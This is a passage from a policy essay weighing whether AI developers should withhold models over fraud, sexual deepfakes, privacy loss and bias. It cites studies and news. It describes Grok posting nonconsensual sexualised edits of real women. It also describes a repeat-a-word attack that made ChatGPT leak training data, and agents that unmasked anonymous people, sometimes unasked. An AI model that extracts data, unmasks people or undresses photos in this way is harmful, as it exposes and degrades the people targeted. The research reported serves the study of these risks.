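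Other companies were already selling voice cloning with much weaker checks. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, published in March 2025 by the American consumer group Consumer Reports, concluded that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Its researchers had tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to tick a box, or do something similar, to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript asked for a recorded consent statement, but the researchers thought a user could easily get around it. Claburn adds that four of the companies required only a name and an email address to open an account. xAI now sells voice cloning too, from clips of up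 to two minutes.

A fraudster OpenAI turned away could therefore go elsewhere within minutes, so OpenAI's restraint was probably preventing little fraud by 2025. It also inconvenienced few customers, since most were content with the preset voices. Requiring every seller to check for consent would do more good, though criminals could still download free cloning software.

### What the fraud figures show

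The best American figures come from victims who report crimes to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counted 22,364 complaints linked to AI, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime, 2025 | AI-linked losses, $ million | All losses, $ million | AI-linked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 632 | 8,649 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier) | 30 | 3,047 | 1.0% |
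| Fake technical support | 19 | 2,135 | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 19 | 929 | 2.0% |
| Fake jobs and job applicants | 13 | 363 | 3.5% |
| All complaints | 893 | 20,877 | 4.3% |

The true share may well be higher because, as the FBI acknowledges, many victims don't realise that AI wrote the messages or faked the video. But the table doesn't show how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI. The label applies to any complaint with AI-related information, so it may include scams that merely advertised an investment in AI.

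Voice cloning seems to account for a small part of AI-linked losses. In the best-known version, the caller imitates a relative in trouble and begs for money. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these "distress" scams, less than 1% of the total. These victims are also more likely than most to discover the trick, since they eventually speak to the real relative. But criminals also use cloned voices in other frauds, including fake celebrity endorsements of investments.

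British figures come from banks, which record confirmed losses whether or not victims contact the police. However, UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) doesn't separate fraud that used AI from other fraud. In 2025, losses from fraudsters posing as a company's chief executive fell 53%, to £5.6 million, and losses from those posing as bank staff or police were the lowest since 2020. Investment scams rose 40% to a record £221.5 million, and romance scams rose 23% to a record £39.2 million.

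If cheap voice cloning had caused a wave of impersonation, it should have shown up in the categories that fell. Voice cloning could still have done some damage, because the banks' defences were improving and losses might have fallen further without it. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company that contributed to the report, recorded 62% more attempted scams at nine British institutions. The scams that grew depend on long conversations and convincing advertisements, which text and video models can help produce. But victims can take years to notice an investment scam, so some of the 2025 cases began well before that year.

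Police agencies have reached similar conclusions, though they have not separated out AI's share of losses. Riehle, summarising a 2026 report by the EU police agency Europol, writes that generative AI is making scams more convincing and personal. According to the security company Bitdefender, Interpol believes that AI speeds up fraud but that familiar types, such as investment and romance scams, are still the most common.

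Developers can see criminals using their products, but they rarely see what happens to the victims. In its October 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to carry them out. The estimate compares the number of uses, not the money lost or saved, and one successful scam can cost more than many checks save.

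Controlled trials isolate AI's contribution better. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), by Fred Heiding and colleagues, tested phishing emails on 112 participants. Between 30% and 44% clicked the link in emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using rules drawn from psychology, and 19% to 28% for generic phishing. In the team's later trial, AI-written emails did as well as those by human experts. AI therefore seems to have caught up with skilled people quickly, although the two trials used different participants and emails. Neither trial measured how many people would have handed over money.

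Fraud is severe enough to matter, at least if small losses are added together. One more model probably adds only modest harm where good substitutes exist, and victims can recover much of the money. British victims tricked into making payments got back £354 million of the £576 million they lost in 2025, mostly at the banks' expense rather than the criminals'. The risk of fraud supports consent checks for cloning and close monitoring of hosted models, but it is a weak reason to withhold a whole model from the public.

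### Grok's image tool

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature that let them alter real photographs with Grok, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. They could ask the chatbot's account to undress a woman, put her in a bikini or change her pose, and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest rose sharply two days later, when Elon Musk, whose company xAI owns X, shared an AI-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

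Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

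The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a broader definition that included men and children. It classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualised and from this estimated a total of about 3 million over 11 days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, implying about 23,000 in all. Because 101 is a small count, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000.

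The Center's figure of three million is an estimate of Grok's sexualised images, not of victims. It includes pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and the Center did not assess whether they had consented, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. A smaller study suggests that most had not. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* reported that a doctoral researcher in Dublin collected about 500 posts, and nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added.

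X limited the tool to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing, and it blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app or website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the app was still undressing real people.

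Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the European Commission opened a formal inquiry on 26 January. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that the tool had kept running in the US with little government intervention.

An estimate of marginal risk has to include how easily people can use a tool and how far its output spreads. Websites and apps for undressing people in photographs already existed, and Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok. A review that compared only abilities might therefore have missed most of the risk Grok added. The number of images Grok posted rose 14-fold because the tool was easy to use and was part of a large social network where strangers would see the results.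 For comparison, one of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. The totals aren't equivalent, since the forum hosted videos and many of Grok's images were milder, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

### Open models and child abuse imagery

Users of open image models can train a small extra file on photographs of a real person to make the model reproduce that person's face and body. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford found nearly 35,000 such files available to the public, with almost 15 million downloads since late 2022. About 96% of the files depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Not everyone who downloads such a file makes sexual images, but the developer of the original model can't see or stop those who do.

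The same methods produce images of child abuse. Fortune (2025) reported Europol's finding that AI had significantly increased the amount of this material online and made it harder to identify offenders. Investigators may also spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026* (2026) also describes production as rising. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. A rise that steep almost certainly means that realistic video became much easier to make, although the figures also partly reflect where the charity's analysts looked.

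### Why sexual imagery is a stronger reason than fraud

Honest users lose very little if a model refuses to make sexual images of real people. A swimwear shop may want to show customers how its products would look on them, and some adults want erotic pictures of themselves. A company could serve these users after checking consent, or refuse them without doing much harm. Voice cloning has more valuable uses, as the young patient's case shows, and the abilities used in written fraud are more valuable still. Honest businesses, for example, need to write persuasive messages about overdue payments.

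Harmful requests are also easier to recognise for sexual deepfakes than for fraud. The user asks the model to undress the victim in a photograph, whereas a fraudulent email about an overdue bill may be identical to a genuine one except for the sender's identity or the bank account. A photograph doesn't show whether the person consented, which is a good reason to refuse all such edits unless the user can prove consent.

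Each victim is also an identifiable person with a serious complaint, so the case for protecting her doesn't depend on adding up many people's small losses, which Scanlon rejects.

Fraud leaves more chances to prevent or repair the harm than sexual deepfakes do. The target of a scam can hang up, and the bank can delay or refund the payment. A woman depicted in one of Grok's images could do nothing before it appeared, and saved copies can remain after the post is deleted.

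A company can prevent much sexual imagery with little loss to other users, which favours acting on it first. Fraud may still do more damage overall, and a pensioner who loses her life savings may suffer more than someone who appears in a mild bikini picture.

The US government has treated these images more seriously than AI companies do in their safety frameworks. In 2024, draft guidance from its AI Safety Institute listed child abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images alongside weapons and cyberattacks, according to comments on the draft by two American non-profits, CDT and Data & Society.

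### Blocking the ability or withholding the model

An obvious objection is that these harms don't justify withholding a model. xAI could have blocked edits that undress people and still offered every other kind of image editing, just as OpenAI released Voice Engine's speech generation without its voice cloning. If a company can block one narrow ability, withholding the whole model deprives people of its other uses for no gain.

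For hosted models this is mostly right, if the block works before release. xAI launched the editing feature first and took 16 days to restrict edits of real people. At the average rate Conger and colleagues measured, each day of delay meant about 200,000 more sexualised images of women. A tester could have found the problem in minutes by asking Grok to edit a photo of a real person to show them in a bikini. xAI could have held back the editing feature until it refused such requests and kept the rest of Grok online, so users would only have had a short wait for that feature.

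Filters also miss some requests. If users made 200,000 such requests a day and a filter stopped 99% of them, 2,000 images would still get through. Many people would give up after a few refusals, and the company could ban those who kept trying. A stricter filter would catch more but also block more innocent pictures. Those mistakes may affect some groups more than others. CDT and Data & Society cite research in which automated filtering of training data disproportionately removed images of LGBTQ people. A developer could reasonably tolerate more false alarms to prevent child abuse imagery than to prevent swimsuit pictures of adults.

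The objection is much weaker for open weights, because users can remove the block. A developer that has filtered sexual content out of the training data could check the result with the kind of tampering test that Tse and colleagues recommend. It would retrain a copy of the model on sexual images of consenting adults and on 20 photographs of a volunteer. If the retrained copy produces convincing sexual images of the volunteer, the developer has a good reason to keep the weights private and offer the model on its own servers.

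The case for withholding a new model depends on how much it adds to older open models in realism, ease of use or type of output. A slightly sharper image generator may add little, but the first open model to make realistic video cheap to produce could add a great deal, as the Internet Watch Foundation's figures suggest. Withholding that model's weights would protect people until a comparable model appeared.

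## Privacy loss

A company can have two privacy reasons to withhold a model. The model, or the service built on it, may hold personal data that the company collected unlawfully or can't keep secret. People could also use the model to expose someone, for example by recognising a face, working out where a photograph was taken or linking an anonymous account to a name.

A model can reveal personal data from its training or identify people by piecing clues together, and it can do either without the other. A chatbot trained only on licensed novels would hold little personal data, but with a search engine it might still unmask an anonymous blogger. A hospital chatbot too weak to identify anyone could still repeat patient records from its training data. A company can sometimes deal with unlawful data by deleting it or retraining the model, but neither step removes a model's general ability to piece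 clues together.

### Personal data in the model and its service

Language models memorise some of their training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. It eventually began to reproduce training data instead, including real people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200.

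The service around a model can also leak what users type. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards, according to the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) from the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The leak prompted the Garante to investigate.

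### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, gave false information about real people, and did not check users' ages, although its own terms excluded children under 13. The authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires a legal basis, such as consent, for any use of personal data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

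The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions for lifting the order. The table combines some of them.

| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how training uses their data | 30 April | Published a notice |
| Let people object to that use | 30 April | Added online forms |
| Correct false personal data or, if that is impossible, delete it | 30 April | Accepted requests, but was still researching correction |
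| Base training on consent or "legitimate interest", not on a contract | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| Ask users their age | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users for confirmation |
| Run an information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Ran newspaper interviews and notices without the Garante's agreement |
| Plan a real age check | 31 May | Proposed several methods, and chose an outside company in September |

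ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, according to Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* (2023). Italians had lost a useful tool for about four weeks, which disrupted some of their work, but people across Europe gained new ways to object to OpenAI's use of their data. The order mainly put pressure on OpenAI to change its practices. The Garante didn't require it to retrain the model, so any personal data the model had memorised was probably still there when ChatGPT came back.

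In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" (quoted in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). It also penalised OpenAI for failing to notify it of the March leak and to run the agreed campaign.

A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close*, the judge ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in one EU country normally answers to that country's regulator for its cross-border activities. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, so the court held that the unfinished Italian case should have moved to Ireland.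 The annulment is therefore weak evidence against the original order, which the Garante issued when OpenAI had no recognised European establishment.

### DeepSeek and products held back from Europe

The Garante used the same power against the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 January 2025. Two days earlier, it had asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected, on what legal basis, and whether the company stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The Garante found this answer wholly inadequate and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data at once. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

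OpenAI negotiated with the Italian regulator because it wanted to keep its customers there, whereas DeepSeek disputed the regulator's authority over it. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, which Italians could still download. Someone who ran R1 on their own computer would send no conversations to China, so open weights solved the service's most urgent privacy problem. But they also made the personal data in the model permanent, because no regulator could remove it from every downloaded copy.

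Other companies have kept products out of the EU before any regulator banned them. Google delayed its chatbot Bard there until July 2023, after the Irish regulator said it had received too little information about privacy. In June 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU when the same regulator asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts. Meta released a more limited version in March 2025. It also excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for its first open models that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable regulation.

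These delays show that privacy law can hold back a release, but not how harmful the products would have been. A company may withhold a product because it expects the product to hurt people, because it fears a fine for something harmless, or because it hopes disappointed customers will press for looser rules. Meta's licence protected Europeans' privacy especially poorly, because it barred Europeans from using the models while people elsewhere could still use them on Europeans' photographs.

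### Models trained on unlawful data

The Italian case did not settle what should happen to a model trained unlawfully. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024) reports that Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators, for a common position on this and related questions. The Board answered in Opinion 28/2024.

A trained model falls outside the GDPR only if it is anonymous. Under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, the chance that someone could extract personal data from the model, or obtain it through ordinary questions, must be insignificant. The version of ChatGPT that Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from would probably have failed that test.

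*Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* summarises the Board's scenarios for a model that contains unlawfully processed data. If the company that trained the model also runs it, regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If a different company adopts the model, it should check how the developer trained it, for instance by finding out whether a court or regulator has ruled against the developer. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the unlawful training doesn't make its later operation unlawful, though the GDPR still covers any new personal data that users enter.

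Regulators can respond with a fine, a temporary limit on processing, or an order to erase some or all of the training data. According to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed* (2024), they can also order the company to delete the model if that is proportionate given the facts and the possibility of retraining. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face-recognition software it had developed using customers' pictures without proper consent.

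One objection to the rule on anonymised models is that it lets a company profit from data it had no right to use, provided it anonymises the model afterwards. The company could still face a fine for the original breach, but a fine may be cheaper than training a new model. On the other hand, destroying a useful model that no longer reveals personal data would do little for the people whose data went into it. The case for withholding is strongest before release, while the developer can still retrain the model and no other business depends on it.

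### Recognising faces

When OpenAI added image analysis to GPT-4, the model could recognise some people, mainly public figures, from their faces, which created a privacy risk. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the company trained the model to refuse requests to identify people this way, and that it refused more than 98% of them in internal tests. The company released the rest of the image feature in September 2023.

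The loss of face descriptions mainly affected blind people. Be My Eyes, an app that connects them with sighted volunteers, had been testing GPT-4's descriptions of photographs since March. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted descriptions of their own faces or those of people they met. Jonathan Mosen, a blind tester in New Zealand, told The New York Times that summer that the app had stopped describing faces and that he thought he should have the same information as a sighted person.

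OpenAI compromised by working on a way for Be My Eyes to describe faces without naming anyone. This restored much of the benefit, but a blind user still couldn't learn which colleague had just walked in. A narrower permission could solve that. Microsoft's Seeing AI app, for example, let blind users save the faces of people they knew and recognised only those. A stalker could abuse such a feature too, but he couldn't use it to learn a stranger's name.

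The block probably prevented little exposure, because face-search websites such as PimEyes already let anyone search for other pictures of a stranger. But ChatGPT had far more users than those sites, and the Grok episode shows how much a convenient tool can add to an existing harm.

### Unmasking people from text and photographs

A model's ability to identify people from their faces is fairly easy to block because the request is obvious. Language models can also identify people from scattered details in their writing, and researchers have recently measured how well and how cheaply the models do this.

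*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied personal traits such as occupation, health and family situation. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify the people behind accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) gave models invented interviews based on public facts about real people, with the names removed. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary outdoor photographs without famous landmarks.

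| Experiment | Target | Result | Cost or time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Traits of 220 Twitter users | 82–91% of inferred traits correct, depending on the model and type of user | $0.59 and 30 seconds |
| Lermen and colleagues | Names of 338 Hacker News users | 67% named correctly | $1–4 |
| Wen and Li | Names of 822 people behind invented interviews | 47–48% named correctly by the five best set-ups | 41–258 seconds |
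| Shi and colleagues | Locations of 525 photographs | 26% placed within 1 km by the better model | $0.17 |

Human investigators could already do much of this. Du and colleagues estimate that a person would need about an hour for each profile, at roughly 50 times the cost. The change therefore most affects people whom nobody would have paid an investigator to find.

The success rates overstate the danger to a typical user. The Hacker News users had all linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and the researchers then removed the links and other direct identifiers. People who link their accounts this way probably leave more clues to their identity than people who try to stay anonymous. Wen and Li also chose people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. When they examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, they found verified matches for only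 43, or 3.4%. Scientists who discussed their past research were much easier to identify. Lermen and colleagues appear to have identified 9 of 33, though they couldn't be certain of the matches.

Wrong answers are dangerous too, since a harasser may go after whoever the model names. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of named people who are the right ones:

*precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)*

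Here π is the share of accounts that have a match, meaning that their owner is among the candidates. Of those accounts, the model names a share T correctly and a share M wrongly. F is the share of the remaining accounts that it wrongly links to somebody. Suppose T is 50%, M is 2% and F is 1%. If every account has a match, 96% of the names are right. If only one account in 100 has a match, 33% are right. An attacker can reduce such errors by accepting only the model's most confident answers. The researchers estimated that 90% of names could then be right even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but the attack would find only about 9% of the people it could have found.

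Removing names from a text before publishing it gives limited protection. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one model had identified the speaker, and used standard software to mask the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified the speaker in 85% of them. Telling the models to respect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75% to 22%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which named nobody under that instruction, still found pages naming the speaker in 62% of cases.

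Models sometimes identify people without being asked. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents an anonymous record and a second source containing names, and asked for a harmless analysis of the two. Claude 4.5 linked the record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A privacy instruction reduced such identifications but also made the agents worse at their assigned task.

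These results make a block much harder to design than OpenAI's block on faces. An attacker can ask for a summary of someone's posts, then a search for similar profiles, then a ranking of the candidates, and each request looks innocent on its own. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably detect this kind of misuse.

Withholding one more closed model would also add little protection now. Two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's experiment used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights are public. Without web search, those two and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named 15–28% of the speakers from what they had learned in training. The two privacy problems overlap here because personal data stored in a model helps it expose people, even without internet access.

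Wen and Li want developers to test for re-identification before release. The most useful test would measure how many more people the new model can name than the best open model at the same error rate. If the gain is large, the developer could keep the weights private and watch for customers who process thousands of profiles, without restricting ordinary use.

### A right or an interest to balance

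How large a gain would justify withholding a model depends on what kind of claim people have to privacy. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) that a right takes priority over ordinary gains in general welfare. A government may limit one person's right to protect another's, or to prevent a disaster, but not merely because most people would be somewhat better off. On this view, convenience for a million users can't justify releasing a model that would expose one woman to the man she fled.

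In "The Right of Privacy" (1978), Richard Posner treated privacy like any other good, with benefits and drawbacks. He argued that people often want it to hide facts that others have good reason to know, as when a job applicant conceals a criminal record. He thought the law should protect information when secrecy does more good than disclosure.

Balancing explains why we tolerate search engines, which endanger some people but are useful to almost everyone. Its weakness is that the benefits to a large majority are easy to count, while the people who most need anonymity, such as dissidents and abuse survivors, are few and have good reason not to come forward. European law combines the two views. It treats data protection as a fundamental right, but the GDPR's preamble says that it "is not an absolute right" and must be balanced against other rights. Legitimate interest, the legal basis OpenAI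 chose for training, requires this kind of balancing.

### Missing children and stalkers

If a new model could estimate where someone is now by comparing a photograph of them with pictures from across the web, police could use it to find missing children, but stalkers could also use it to find people who have moved away from them. Stalking is common enough for this to matter. Shi and colleagues cite an official estimate that 2.7 million people in the United States were stalked with technology in 2019.

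Suppose a public release would save 75 children a year from serious harm but lead to 600 serious attacks by stalkers. Someone who balances interests, as Posner does, would oppose the release, but would probably support it if it led to only 30 attacks. Dworkin's view could allow the release in either case, because the children's rights are also at stake. The two views differ more if 50 million other people would enjoy tracing old school friends. On Posner's view, their pleasure counts in favour of release and might be enough to justify it, but on Dworkin's it can't outweigh a stalking victim's right.

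On a stricter theory, it matters who violates the right. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that we may not violate someone's rights even to prevent worse violations by others. A company that collects people's photographs without permission may itself violate their rights. When a stalker uses the company's model, the stalker commits the violation and the company has only made it easier. Nozick's argument therefore applies more directly to unlawfully collected data than to a model's dangerous abilities.

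Gated access is better than a public release on both Posner's and Dworkin's views. If only police and child-protection charities could use the model, it might still save 70 of the 75 children and lead to two attacks by corrupt insiders. But the model would have to search through pictures of millions of people who are neither missing nor suspected of anything. The American company Clearview AI built a face-search system for police from billions of photographs it took from websites. Investigators have used it to identify children in abuse images. The Garante fined the company €20 million in 2022 for unlawfully processing people's data.

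The EU's AI Act treats these cases differently. It bans building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. But it lets countries allow police to use live face recognition in public places to search for a missing person, normally with advance approval from a court or an independent authority. Outside approval matters because a parent who reports a child missing may be the person the family is hiding from. A company that gave access to anyone who sent a photograph and a worried message could help an abuser find the family.

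## Bias and unequal treatment

Face recognition can help a stalker identify someone, but its errors can cause harm too, as when a false match leads police to arrest the wrong person. Early systems made far more mistakes with some groups than with others. This unequal accuracy is one kind of bias that can count against releasing a model. A model can also produce stereotyped or demeaning output, such as pictures that show nurses as women and doctors as men. And it can make unequal decisions about people, such as recommending an interview for a man but not for a woman with an identical résumé.

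Developers have to test for each kind of bias differently. They can measure differences in accuracy by comparing a model's answers with the correct ones for each group, and detect unequal decisions by changing only the name on an application. Stereotypes are harder to score because there is nothing wrong with a single picture of a male doctor, so developers have to look for a pattern across hundreds of pictures.

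### Why fairness measures conflict

Most people would want a fair model for screening job applicants to make mistakes equally often in every group and to make equally reliable selections from each group, but these two aims usually conflict.

Suppose a model screens 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Half of the applicants in group A are qualified, but only a fifth of those in group B are, perhaps because fewer people in group B could afford the training. These shares are the groups' base rates. Precision is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.

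| | Group A | Group B, with A's error rates | Group B, with A's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Qualified and selected | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Unqualified and selected | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 40 (5%) |
| Precision | 80% | 50% | 80% |

With equal error rates, half of the applicants selected from group B are unqualified, which may make employers distrust all of them. With equal precision, an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get through as one from group B. The general formula is:

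*precision = bS / (bS + (1 − b)F)*

Here *b* is the base rate, and *S* and *F* are the shares of qualified and unqualified applicants the model selects. If both groups have the same *S* and *F*, and *S* is above zero, precision differs whenever *b* does, unless *F* is zero, as it would be with perfect prediction.

Much of this research followed a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved a version of the conflict for risk scores, and *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concluded that when base rates differ, "you can't have it all". *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offered a partial solution. It showed that a score can have the same meaning in every group (for example, 70% of people with a given score reoffend, whatever their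 race) and still lead to decisions with equal error rates, although the precision of those decisions would differ between groups.

A developer can't show that a general-purpose model is unbiased in every sense. The developer can choose a measure of bias for one use, such as hiring, but even then base rates vary from job to job.

### Facial recognition

The best-known evidence of unequal accuracy is Gender Shades, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested how well systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii could identify the gender of people in photographs. The three systems misidentified darker-skinned women 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% of the time, according to MIT News. For women with the darkest skin, two of the systems were wrong about 47% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. The highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%, according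 to the MIT Media Lab.

Those figures soon went out of date. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test for "Actionable Auditing" (2019), the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2% for Microsoft and 17% for IBM. Amazon, which was not in the first study, had a rate of 31%. Fortune (2020) reported that the American Civil Liberties Union had also found that Amazon's Rekognition software matched 28 members of Congress to mug shots, and that Amazon disputed the findings.

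In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all held back facial recognition technology. IBM (2020) told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition, that it opposed racial profiling and mass surveillance, and that police tools needed audited bias tests. Amazon did not mention bias when it barred police from using Rekognition for a year to give Congress time to write rules. It still let charities use the software to look for missing children and trafficking victims. Microsoft's president promised not to sell the technology to American police until there was a national law "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*).

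IBM returned to facial recognition about three years later. Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, revealed that the company had signed a $69.8 million contract with the British government for a system that would match faces for immigration officers and police. IBM replied that comparing suspects with a database was not mass surveillance. But in September 2020 it had said this kind of matching was the most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

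In 2021, Amazon extended its ban on police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software, until further notice without explaining why, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021). A former employee alleges in a British lawsuit that the company sold Rekognition to police anyway, which Amazon denies (Biometric Update, *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*). Biometric Update later reported that Amazon's cloud business has meanwhile promoted other companies' police tools, including face tracking.

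Microsoft still bans American state and local police from using its face recognition. In 2022 it also retired features that guessed a person's gender, age or emotions, because customers could use them to stereotype people or deny them services. It kept those features for a few accessibility tools such as Seeing AI. It also began vetting new customers for face recognition.

Police could still buy from specialists such as Clearview AI, so the three bans may have prevented few false arrests. However, the bans had little effect on other customers, because each company withheld a narrow tool only from police, whose mistakes can deprive people of their liberty.

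### Imagen and Gemini

Google's Imagen is a clearer case of a company withholding a whole model partly because of bias. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), the paper that introduced it, reported that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match occupations to Western gender stereotypes. Google was also worried about misuse, and did not release the code or a public demo.

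Within months, anyone could use rival image generators online. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) found that these generators produced stereotypes even when users asked for something else. Withholding Imagen therefore did little, if anything, to reduce the number of stereotyped images in circulation. It did give Google time to work on the problem, and the company released later versions to customers in 2023.

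In February 2024 Google added image generation, based on Imagen 2, to its chatbot Gemini. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which made sense for a request like "a person walking a dog". But Gemini also did this for requests about specific historical groups, and produced images of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of 1943. It also refused some harmless requests for pictures of white people. Google paused all images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after launch. It began restoring them in late August with a newer model, first for paying subscribers.

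Google's correction for one bias had caused another. Testing the model on a few dozen historical requests before launch would probably have exposed the fault, and Google could then have held back pictures of people for a few weeks instead of six months. The pause was well targeted, because users could still use the rest of Gemini.

### Audits of current models

In hiring, newer models are often biased in the opposite direction from older ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models about 6,000 real American job advertisements. For each advertisement they invented four pairs of candidates who differed only in their names, one distinctively Black and one distinctively white. The models saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to a phone interview. A similar comparison covered men and women. Four of the models show the range:

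| Model | Racial gap, in percentage points | Gender gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | None detected | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | None detected | None detected |

The researchers modelled their test on an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The companies contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names, or 1.6 points less after adjusting for employer and occupation. GPT-3.5-turbo was therefore about as biased as the human recruiters. None of the newer models significantly favoured white names, though Gao and colleagues consider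 a preference for Black names unfair too.

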